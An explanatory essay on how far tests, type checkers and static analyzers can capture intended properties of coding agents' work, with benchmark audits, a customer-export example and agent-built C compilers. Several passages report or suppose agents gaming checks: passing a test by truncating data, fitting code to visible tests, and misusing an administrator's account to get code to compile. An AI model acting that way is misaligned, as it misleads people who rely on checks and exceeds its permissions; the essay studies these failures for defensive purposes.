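# Which Properties of AI Agents' Work Can Deterministic Checks Capture?

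## What it means for a check to capture a property

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs commands such as a build or a test suite, reads the results, and repeats until it finishes or abandons the task. Programmers have long used programs to check code, and many now rely on these checks to decide whether an agent's work is acceptable, often without reading all of it themselves. The usefulness of a check depends on how closely what it tests matches what the programmer wanted.

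Agents usually deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared code base that other developers can review, revise and merge. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. About 60% of those involving an agent changed test code, almost the same share as among the rest. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) examined 4,882 agent-generated pull requests in Java and Python, and found test changes in only 49.6% of those that changed code. So agents often deliver work with checks they may have written themselves, or with no new checks.

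### Kinds of checker

A deterministic checker always gives the same pass or fail verdict for the same output in the same environment. The most familiar kind is the test, which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, illustrates this with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester needs another source to confirm that 1900 was not a leap year. That source is called the test oracle. Fuzzers and property-based testers generate many inputs and check for crashes or violations of general rules, so people don't have to write every case by hand.

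Other checkers examine code without running it, which programmers call static analysis. A type checker confirms that each operation gets a kind of value it can handle, so it would reject code that multiplies a date by a name. Linters search the source text for unwanted patterns, such as unused variables. Deeper static analyzers trace how values could travel through a program, for instance from a web form into a database query. Structural rules govern how code is organized, such as which modules may import which. A proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical argument that the program meets a stated condition on all possible inputs.

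Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) calls tests, linters, type checkers and structural analysis "computational" controls. They run on an ordinary processor in milliseconds to seconds, and their results are reliable. "Inferential" controls, such as AI code review, use a language model to interpret the work. They are slower and more expensive, and their verdicts can vary between runs.

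The line between computational and inferential checks doesn't always separate behavior from style. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow instructions, uses scripts to check constraints such as a required keyword or an exact value, and a second AI agent to check constraints that are subjective or take complex steps to verify. It assigns all functional requirements to the second agent because they are so complex to verify.

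### Two sets and two kinds of error

An intended property is something the person making a request wants to be true of the result. It holds for some of the code changes an agent could submit and fails for the others, so for the purpose of checking, the property is the set P of acceptable changes. A checker is a rule that accepts a set A of changes and rejects the rest. The check captures the property exactly if A and P are the same set. A change in A but not in P is a false accept, because the check passes although the property is absent. A change in P but not in A is a false reject.

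*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a false reject from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming tasks. The task asked for Python type hints to appear in a certain kind of diagram. The tests imported a helper function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a program that drew the diagrams correctly would fail unless it happened to include a function with that name. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a false accept in a task whose tests checked only that one piece of compressed data was shorter than another. The agent's code passed by cutting the end off the data, which left an invalid compressed file.

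Software researchers call the two ideal cases "sound" and "complete", but they disagree about which is which. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls an oracle "sound" if it makes no false accepts and "complete" if it makes no false rejects. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) reverses these meanings for specifications. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this confusion.

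Neither error rate means much without the other, because a checker can avoid all false rejects by accepting everything, or all false accepts by rejecting everything. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measured both rates for checks that four coding agents built from written specifications. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of 291 tasks and rejected a valid program on 15% to 27%. GPT-5.6-sol's checks caught violations on eight percentage points more of the tasks than GLM-5.3's, but they also rejected valid programs on eight points more, so a score for detection alone would have made GPT-5.6-sol look clearly better.

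The same trade-off appears when a team combines several checks. An output has to pass all of them, so each new check can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged. As a result, the number of false accepts can only fall or stay the same, while the number of false rejects can only rise or stay the same.

Both errors are common in benchmarks for comparing agents. Yao and colleagues re-examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks, and showed that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. For each of these solutions, they produced a new test that it failed and a reference solution passed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* documents the opposite error in an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. The audit covered the tasks most likely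 to have bad tests, so this figure is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark.

False rejects are harder to find than false accepts. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) points out that one wrong change that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a failure doesn't by itself show whether the change or the test is at fault.

All these counts need an independent way to tell whether an output belongs in P, and strictly speaking there is none. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's intent as a set of programs, much like P, and notes that no one can test membership in it directly because it exists only in the user's mind. There may not even be a single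 set. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume one ground truth for a software system, since engineers and users may disagree about what behavior is correct. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for P, such as a reference solution or a panel of reviewers, and any faults in the stand-in carry over into their error counts.

### From wish to verdict

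A check is connected to the property P only through a chain of steps. Someone wants something and states part of it in a prompt or bug report. That person, a colleague, or the agent then turns the statement into an exact condition, the specification. A procedure tests that condition using evidence such as the source text or the output of a test run.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe a similar chain for measurement in the social sciences, from a broad concept through an explicit definition and an instrument to the measurement itself. They separate the steps to keep disputes about the definition distinct from disputes about the instrument, so that people who could never build the instrument can still take part in disputes about the definition. Likewise, a sales manager who knows what a refund is can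 help settle a definition without being able to read the test.

A property can drop out at any step, so "this cannot be checked" has several meanings.

The simplest reason a check can miss a property is that nobody stated the property. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person wants 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants every copy of the repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. Councilman and colleagues use the request "create a file at /some/path", which leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions. They expect a specification based on such a request to accept more programs than the user would, which leads to false accepts. The difference between the specification and what the user wants is called the specification gap, and no later checker can close it.

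Agents fill in some of what people leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, withheld requirements from the prompts of three older models. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement almost every time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. A more recent case study, *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), found a similar split when an agent moved an old system to new code. The agent carried over rules that the old code expressed directly. It dropped others that depended on optional parameters and configuration values, including one that stopped users from deleting certain built-in codes.

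Other wishes are clear but hard to turn into an exact condition because they depend on context or on the future. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The software that controls the turnstile can lock or unlock it, and gets a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when someone walks in. Its specification can mention only events that the software shares with the outside world, can constrain only those it controls, and cannot refer to later events. To derive such a specification from the requirement, the engineer has to assume that nobody enters without pushing the barrier. If a visitor climbs over it, the zoo loses a fare even though the software has met its specification.

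Context matters just as much inside a program. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that produced duplicate results from a database. The first fix added a single function call. It passed all the tests and the developers accepted it, but they reverted it when it turned out to handle duplicates wrongly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django sites use. The lasting fix came nearly ten years later, after reviewers weighed three alternatives. When Yu and colleagues gave the problem to a recent agent, it chose the same call as the first fix and passed the benchmark's tests. A test run on PostgreSQL could have exposed the fault, but the reviewers' choice among three designs is harder to reduce to a condition. Yu and colleagues argue that design constraints, the limits on how a change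 may be built, cannot be executed like a test, because the same design decision can take different forms in code depending on the context.

An agent that misreads a request can write the same misreading into both its code and its tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

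Even an exact condition can take too much computation to decide, and for many questions about what programs do, no general decision procedure exists. A compiler, for example, must preserve the meaning of every one of infinitely many valid programs. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, reports that a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude had passed a large standard test suite but still contained 34 serious bugs that were easy to find. The compiler's required behavior was clear, but the tests sampled too little of it.

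Last, the evidence a check needs may be missing. Barr and colleagues count many things as observable, including a program's running time, the state of its database and the heat it gives off. But a procedure can use only what someone has arranged to record by the time it runs. A test on a developer's laptop has no access to next month's traffic or a customer's confused expression.

### A customer export

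Suppose a company runs a web application where many businesses keep their customer records. A product manager asks an agent to "add a button that exports the customer list to a spreadsheet file, with each customer's total purchases". The manager wants at least the ten things below, but has stated only about two of them.

| Intended property | Step most at risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is valid and opens in a spreadsheet | Procedure | The format has clear rules, but names can contain commas, quotation marks and line breaks in endless combinations |
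| The totals are correct | Exact condition | "Total purchases" may or may not include tax, refunds and canceled orders |
| No other business's customers appear | Statement | It seems too obvious to mention |
| The export is fast | Exact condition, then evidence | Nobody gave a number of seconds, and the test database holds 50 customers where a real one holds 400,000 |
| The existing pages still work | Statement | The request covers only the new button |
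| The code reuses existing functions | Exact condition | Whether an old function is close enough to reuse depends on the code base |
| Names in the code are sensible | Exact condition | A rule can fix how a name is spelled, but its fitness depends on what the code does |
| The change adds no needless machinery | Exact condition | A background queue may be excessive for one business and necessary for another |
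| A later developer can add a column cheaply | Exact condition | The cost arises in a change that nobody has requested yet |
| The sales team finds the file useful | Evidence | People use the file only after the checks have run |

How much a property matters has little to do with where in the chain it is at risk. A leak of another business's customers would be the worst failure on the list, yet the first remedy is to add one sentence to the request. That sentence makes the condition fairly exact, but the difficulty then moves down the chain, because the condition has to hold for every account and every way of reaching the export. By contrast, however often the manager writes "make it useful to the sales team", the evidence of usefulness will still arrive weeks later, perhaps when the sales team is still copying names by hand.

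Several rows also contain an easy property that could be mistaken for the hard one. A team can require function names to be in lower case with underscores, but that rule will accept an uninformative name like do_stuff_2. It can also set a limit of five seconds for the export and measure it on 50 customers. Each check captures its own condition, and false accepts occur when someone takes a pass to mean that the work satisfies the original wish.

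Checks on written work other than code have the same weakness. A program can confirm that a report's citations lead to real publications much more easily than it can confirm that those publications support the claims. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) put unsolved biomedical questions to AI agents and found that over 99% of their citations led to a real paper. About 15.9% of those papers did not support the claim by one language model's judgment, or 10.6% by another's. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

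## Tests: behavior on the inputs someone chose

A test sets up an input, runs the program, observes something about the run and compares that with an expected result. Suppose a developer wants to check the totals in the customer export an agent has built. Her test empties a practice database and adds one customer with orders of $40 and $60 and a refund of $10. It runs the export, reads the total in that customer's row and compares it with 90.

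Each step limits what the test can catch. Barr and colleagues define input as anything that can affect the program's behavior, including its configuration and database contents. Most tests hold nearly all of this fixed, so Django's first fix for duplicate results could pass its tests and still go wrong on PostgreSQL. Tests also observe only part of what the program does. The developer's test reads a single number and would pass even if the next row held another business's customer. The comparison depends on the figure of 90, which she could write down only after deciding that refunds reduce the total.

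### Where the right answer comes from

With one customer and three transactions, the developer can work out the answer by hand, but often nobody can. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place", as Barr and colleagues quote her. A program that forecasts next week's weather is one example, because testers don't have the correct forecast to compare with its output. More commonly, the answer can be found but takes a lot of work, like the totals for 400,000 customers. The difficulty of telling correct behavior from incorrect behavior on a given input is called the oracle problem, and programmers have several ways around it.

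One way to test a program is to compare its output with that of a second program that does the same job, called a reference implementation. If the two disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. They may also agree because they share a mistake, which is a particular worry when the same model wrote both. An older version of the program can also serve as the reference. Programmers call this regression testing, and it assumes that people still want the old behavior. If a company decides to leave tax out of its totals, correct new code will fail the old tests until someone updates them.

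Another way is to check conditions that must hold for every input. The output of a sorting function must be in order and must contain the same items as the input. A tester can check both conditions on thousands of random lists without knowing the sorted lists in advance. She needs both, because a function that always returned an empty list would pass the first. Regehr used a similar pair of checks when he had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write functions that a compiler uses to work out facts about the values in a program. One tool checked that the facts were true, and another measured how precise they were. Either goal alone is easy to meet, because a function that derives no facts makes no errors, and a function that is allowed to be wrong can easily be precise. With both checks in place, Codex wrote better functions than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler.

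Testers can also compare the results of several runs of the same program, which researchers call metamorphic testing. Barr and colleagues give the example of a function that computes *e* to the power of a number. Its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, allowing for rounding, so a tester can check them without knowing either correct value. For the customer export, adding a $25 order should raise one customer's total by $25 and leave the other rows unchanged. A correct program must pass such a check, but an incorrect one can pass too. For example, an exponential function that always returned 1 would pass the first check.

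Fuzzing needs the least knowledge of what a program should do. Crashes and memory errors are almost always faults, so a fuzzer can look for them without a specification, but it will miss a wrong total if the program calculates it without crashing.

### Tests that come from one developer's solution

SWE-bench Verified takes its expected results from changes that human developers made. Its 500 tasks come from reports of bugs and missing features in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of a report and the code from before a developer addressed it. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the two kinds of tests used to grade the agent's patch, or set of edits. "Fail-to-Pass" tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's version, so they check whether the patch fixes the bug or adds the missing feature. "Pass-to-Pass" tests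 pass on both versions, so they check whether the patch breaks features that already worked. The patch must pass all of these tests, which the agent can't see.

The method is fair only if the tests check the request and not one developer's way of meeting it. OpenAI tried to ensure this in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks before it chose the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

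Of the audited tasks, 59.4% were flawed, most of them in one of two ways. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the code that a correct solution didn't need, like the get_annotation function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description left out. One of these tasks came from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that dealt with three bug reports. The description contains only one of the reports, but the tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only what the description asks for will fail.

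Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The benchmark's projects are public, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

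OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 (27.4%) as broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

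Overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions caused false rejects, while tests that barely covered the requested feature caused false accepts. The engineers and the agents who reviewed the tasks differed most on thin coverage, which was the most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agents' review. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

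OpenAI's explanation is that developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and never meant them to judge every possible solution. Maintainers also reject some patches that pass, so better tests alone would not establish that a patch is acceptable.

### What a finite run can show

Even with a perfect oracle, a tester sees only some of a program's possible runs and may have to stop watching before a run ends. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) identified the properties whose violations such a tester could detect. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of program states, and if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such runs.

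A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that two processes never change the same record at once. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so by some finite point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A tester who has watched the run up to that point has refuted the property.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every export request eventually produces a file. Every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P, so after waiting an hour, the tester can't rule out that the file will arrive in the next minute. She can reject the program if she knows it has shut down without producing the file, but not while it is still running.

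Engineers usually replace "eventually" with a deadline. "The file arrives within five minutes" is a safety property, because if the file hasn't arrived by then, nothing that happens later can undo the failure. But the deadline is stricter than "eventually", so the test will reject a program that takes six minutes on a slow machine.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property, as they define it, combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the export produces the right file" combines "it never finishes with a wrong file" and "it finishes". A test can refute the first part without a deadline, but needs one to refute the second.

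Some requirements concern several runs at once. Secrecy is an example from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). No single run can show whether an output depends on a secret, because that requires knowing what the output would have been with a different secret. To test the export for leaks, the developer can run it for one business, change another business's customer record, and run it again with everything else the same. If the first business's file changes, information has leaked, even if each file looks harmless alone.

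A limit on the average response time over all runs is even harder to test. Whether a ten-second delay is acceptable depends on how long every other run takes, so no finite number of slow runs proves a violation. Clarkson and Schneider contrast this with a limit on the average within each run, which a single run can violate. A tester has to estimate the average over all runs from a sample.

### How much 3,000 passes are worth

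Random sampling also lets a tester estimate how much passing tests reveal about untried inputs. Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will receive in use, and a tester draws *n* of those inputs at random. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 inputs, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If all 3,000 inputs pass, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

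For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Each extra digit of reliability requires ten times as many tests, so getting the limit below one failure in a million takes about three million passes.

The rule assumes that the oracle catches every failure, and that the tester samples the inputs independently from the distribution the program will receive in use. It also assumes that nobody used those inputs to write the program. A coding agent that edits its code until 3,000 given tests pass breaks this last assumption. The chance of ending with 3,000 passes is then close to 100%, whatever the program's failure rate in use. In the extreme case, a program could store the 3,000 expected answers in a table and return nonsense for every other input.

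The remedy is to draw 3,000 new inputs after the code is finished. This test is weaker if the agent can keep trying after it fails. A program with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a one in twenty chance of passing each new batch, so an agent that retries with edits that don't lower the failure rate has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Later sections discuss the gap between agents' results on visible and held-out tests.

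*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes an agent-written C compiler. The researchers ran three versions of it on the same 100 random programs and compared the results with those of Clang, an established compiler. The compiler had mistranslated six programs, and after repairs it translated all six correctly. Using the same programs each time made the repairs easy to confirm, but the rule of three can't bound the compiler's failure rate from a reused sample. Even 100 passes on fresh programs would only put that rate below about 3%.

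### Claude's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger project, in which 16 of Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the other feedback the agents received. He argues that the program that verifies an agent's work has to be nearly perfect, or the agent will solve the wrong problem.

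The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites, including the "torture test suite" of GCC, a widely used free compiler. Carlini also used GCC as a reference implementation. When the agents got stuck on the kernel, he had GCC compile most of its files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving some of those files back to GCC.

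Even so, the compiler contained the 34 bugs mentioned earlier. All were miscompilations, in which a compiler accepts a valid program and silently turns it into one that behaves wrongly. Regehr argues that they would not have remained if the agents had also tested with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his research group that generate random C programs. In an early trial posted on GitHub, Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

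The two tools solve the oracle problem differently, as Regehr (2026) explains in a blog post about testing the compiler. YARPGen computes what each of its programs should print. Csmith can't, so testers compile each program with two compilers, or with two settings of one compiler, and compare the results.

In that post, Regehr describes using YARPGen to find miscompiled programs, cutting each one down to a few lines, and giving it to Codex to fix the compiler bug. Nearly all of the 11 bugs they fixed involved numbers of different sizes or signs. In one, the compiler treated certain unsigned numbers as if they always fit in a signed format that holds only half as many positive values, and so picked the wrong shortcut for division. C has many rules for mixing such numbers, and a fixed suite covers only the combinations someone thought to include, while a generator produces new ones for as long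 as it runs.

After the 11 fixes, tests with about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs found no further miscompilations. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate on each tool's programs below about 0.0015%. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialized to its original tests that it could not be repaired.

Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, found much the same in another agent-written compiler, which its developer had tested on a small set of benchmark programs. Most random inputs exposed either a defect or an optimization that the compiler's own checker rejected. A few repairs also eliminated these problems on newly generated inputs. In both projects, passing the original tests was poor evidence of correctness, but the agents had not simply fitted the code to those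 tests.

Random testing also produces false rejects. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can disagree about a program that contains one. Csmith and YARPGen avoid such operations, but shrinking a program can introduce them. This once led Codex to work on a bug that didn't exist, and Regehr threw the work away.

A clean result on 200,000 generated programs is also no evidence about code that a generator never writes. Regehr expects Claude's compiler to have more bugs in the parts of C that neither tool covers. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that after Csmith had all but stopped finding bugs in the leading compilers, other methods still found many. Their explanation is that every generator has biases that keep it from testing some parts of a compiler.

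Professional compilers fail such tests as well. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reported using Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler they tried sometimes generated wrong code without warning. Agents have since made this kind of search much easier. In May 2026, an engineer writing for the newsletter SemiAnalysis described using Codex and Claude to test ptxas, a compiler for NVIDIA's chips. In three days, they found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, though some of the failures probably had the same cause.

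### Testing the tests

A team can measure how strong its tests are before relying on them. The most familiar measure is coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage shows which code no test runs, but a test can run every line of a program without comparing any of the results to what they should be.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests fail when the code is wrong. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* reviews more than three decades of research on it. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small error, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" that mutant. Suppose the export should include orders placed on or before a chosen date, and a mutant includes only those placed before it. A test with an order from the previous month passes on both versions, but a test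 with an order from the chosen date kills the mutant.

Some changes make no difference to behavior, so no fair test can kill them. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that behave differently from the original. If a tool makes 200 mutants, 10 are equivalent to the original, and the tests kill 152 of the rest, the score is 152/190, or 80%. If the original was right, each of the 38 survivors is a wrong program that passes the tests. Finding the equivalent mutants takes human work, since no program can identify them in every case, and running the whole suite on every mutant takes a lot of computing time.

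A high mutation score still leaves large gaps. The tool can only alter code that exists, so it won't reveal that the agent forgot to handle refunds. If the agent misunderstood the request and wrote the same mistake into the code and the tests, the tests will kill as many mutants as they would if both were correct.

Mutation scores also don't measure false rejects. A test that compared the source code with a saved copy, character by character, would kill every mutant but would also reject every other correct way to write the program. The overly strict tests in SWE-bench have a milder form of this fault. To find it, someone has to run the tests on several different solutions known to be correct.

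### Time limits and flaky tests

Tests can check speed as well as results. Claude's C compiler was built without such a check, and even with all its optimizations turned on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimizations off. Regehr suggests that the agents should have had a test that counted the instructions each compiled program executed and compared the count with GCC's. He speculates that they would then have done much better.

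A test with a time limit checks speed only for the amount of data in the test. Suppose the customer export compares every customer with every other customer, so its running time grows with the square of the number of customers. If it takes a thousandth of a second for 50 customers, it will take nearly 18 hours for 400,000. An export that took the same time for 50 customers, but whose running time grew in direct proportion to their number, would take eight seconds for 400,000. Both would pass a test with 50 customers and a five-second limit. A better test would time the export at several sizes and check how quickly the time grows.

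Measured times also vary with the machine and whatever else it is running, so a strict time limit will sometimes reject good code, and a loose one will miss a gradual slowdown. Instruction counts vary less, which makes them easier to use in a pass-or-fail test, but they leave out delays such as waiting for a database.

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. A flaky test can still fit the definition of a deterministic checker, because that definition holds the environment fixed, and the environment includes the clock, the network, the order in which parallel tasks run, and any data that earlier tests left behind. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or the version of Python.

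Small amounts of flakiness add up. If each of 1,000 tests fails once in 1,000 runs for no good reason, about 63% of runs of the whole suite will have at least one such failure. Many teams rerun failed tests and accept a later pass. This removes most of the false rejects but also lets through real faults that appear only some of the time. If a bug makes a test fail in half of its runs, the test still has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

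Developers can make a test's verdicts repeatable by resetting the database before each run, supplying a fixed time and date, and starting the random number generator from the same "seed" so that it produces the same inputs every time. But the test then covers only one set of conditions, and an agent can fit its code to them. For the C compiler, Carlini compromised by giving his test program a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same selection, so it could tell at once if it had broken something. Different agents got different selections, so together they covered the whole suite.

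## Type systems and static analyzers: faults ruled out without running the code

Unlike a test, a type checker or static analyzer can rule out a fault on every run of a program, including runs on inputs nobody thought to try. But no such tool can be right about every program.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem behind this limit in 1953. It concerns a program's behavior, such as whether it ever prints a password, not its text, such as whether any line is longer than 80 characters. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioral property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

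The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a developer had a perfect detector for programs that print a password. To find out whether some program M stops on an input *x*, she could write a new program that runs M on *x*, discards anything M prints, and then prints a password. The new program prints a password only if M stops, so she could give it to the detector without running it and learn from the answer whether M stops. The detector would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

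The same construction works for other properties. The last step of the new program becomes any program that differs from an endless loop in whether it has the property.

An automatic analyzer that takes arbitrary programs must therefore sometimes miss a fault, raise a false alarm, report "unknown", or run forever. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how often this happens, and many programs are easy to analyze. Designers can also make analysis easier by restricting what programmers may write.

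### One program, two analyzers

This short Python program computes the average value of a customer's orders:

```
n = len(orders)
total = sum(orders)
average = 0
if total > 0:
    average = total / n
```

The program never divides by zero. If the customer has no orders, the total is 0 and the last line doesn't run.

A sound static analysis makes no false accepts for the kind of fault it looks for. For this program, it might record only the range of values each variable can have, because tracking every combination would take too long. It would find that *n* can be zero or more and warn that the last line may divide by zero, which is a false reject. A more elaborate analysis could avoid this by tracking how the total depends on the number of orders. But as long as the analysis is sound and always gives an answer, it will falsely reject some other correct program.

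An unsound analysis might warn only if the code sets a divisor to zero or compares it with zero. It would correctly accept this program. But if an agent changes "total > 0" to "total >= 0", a customer with no orders makes the program divide zero by zero and crash. The sound analysis gives the same warning as before, which is now correct, but the unsound one still accepts the program.

Many developers prefer unsound analyzers, since they may stop reading a tool's warnings if most are false. AcaWiki's summary of *A few billion lines of code later*, a 2010 paper about the commercial analyzer Coverity, notes that unsoundness was controversial among researchers around 2000 but later became almost standard in commercial products.

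### From behavior to the form of the code

Type checkers can't decide exactly whether a program will ever give an operation a kind of value it can't handle, because that is a behavioral property. They instead enforce a stricter condition on the form of the code. Each checker has a list of rules, such as that a number times a number is a number. It works up from the smallest expressions to the largest, and accepts the program if every expression gets a type from some rule. No rule covers a number times a date, so the checker rejects any program that contains such an expression.

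For a sound type system, the language's designers can prove once that every program that follows the rules has the behavioral property. However, the checker also rejects some programs that have the property. For example, it will usually reject a line that multiplies a price by a date, even if that line could never run. The programmer then has to rewrite the code to follow the rules.

Programmers can exclude more kinds of mistakes by dividing values into finer types. In many languages, a variable that should hold a customer can also hold "null", meaning no customer, and the program crashes if it then tries to read the customer's name. Null-safe languages have separate types for "a customer" and "a customer or null", and their checkers reject code that reads the name before ruling out null.

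Type checkers can also catch mixed-up units of measure. If dollars and cents have different types, the checker will reject code that adds one to the other, even if the program stores both as ordinary numbers. It can't catch a developer who reads a figure in cents from a file and labels it as dollars.

The programming language Rust applies the idea to memory. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the memory, but the compiler rejects the program unless it can establish that the borrowing ends before the memory is freed. This prevents "use after free", in which a program uses memory it has already freed and that may now contain something else. Attackers often exploit such faults to take control of a program.

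Types can also record that a value has passed a check. Suppose the only way to create an EmailAddress value is to call a function that checks the address's format. Any function that takes an EmailAddress can then rely on that check. Some type systems can express almost any condition on a program, but the programmer then has to supply a proof that the program meets the condition, which the type checker verifies.

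### A refund that requires permission

Suppose an online shop wants only certain employees to issue refunds. Its developers could put a check on every page that offers refunds, but an agent that adds a new page might leave it out. They write two functions instead:

```
authorize_refund(employee, order) -> RefundPermission or null
issue_refund(order, amount, permission: RefundPermission)
```

Only the module that contains authorize_refund can create a RefundPermission. That function looks up the employee's role and returns either a permission or null. If an agent adds a page for bulk refunds that calls issue_refund without a permission, the program won't compile. It also won't compile if the page requests a permission but doesn't handle a null result. The same checks apply to all future pages, whereas a test suite would need a new test for each one.

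But the types don't determine whether the right people get permission. If authorize_refund grants it to anyone with the role "staff", and the shop lists its warehouse trainees as staff, trainees can issue refunds. A version of the function that grants permission to everybody would also compile. An agent could also get the new page to compile by calling authorize_refund with an administrator's account instead of the current user's.

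Better types can prevent some of these faults. The current types let code obtain a permission for a $5 order and use it to refund a $5,000 order. The developers can prevent this by storing the order and a maximum amount inside the permission and having issue_refund read both from it. They still have to decide who may issue refunds, but that decision is now in one short function that a manager and a developer can review together.

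### Following data through a program

Types like EmailAddress protect a program only if its developers have introduced them. Data-flow analysis can find some of the same faults in code that lacks such types. Suppose the customer export lets a user type in a city name, and the code pastes that text into a database query. A malicious user could carry out an injection attack by typing a fragment of the query language instead, which the database would execute.

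To find such faults, an analyzer starts with a list of "sources", where outside data enters the program, and "sinks", where unfiltered data would be dangerous. It follows the data through assignments and function calls and reports every path from a source to a sink that doesn't go through an approved filter. A path may cross a dozen files, so a human reviewer can easily miss it.

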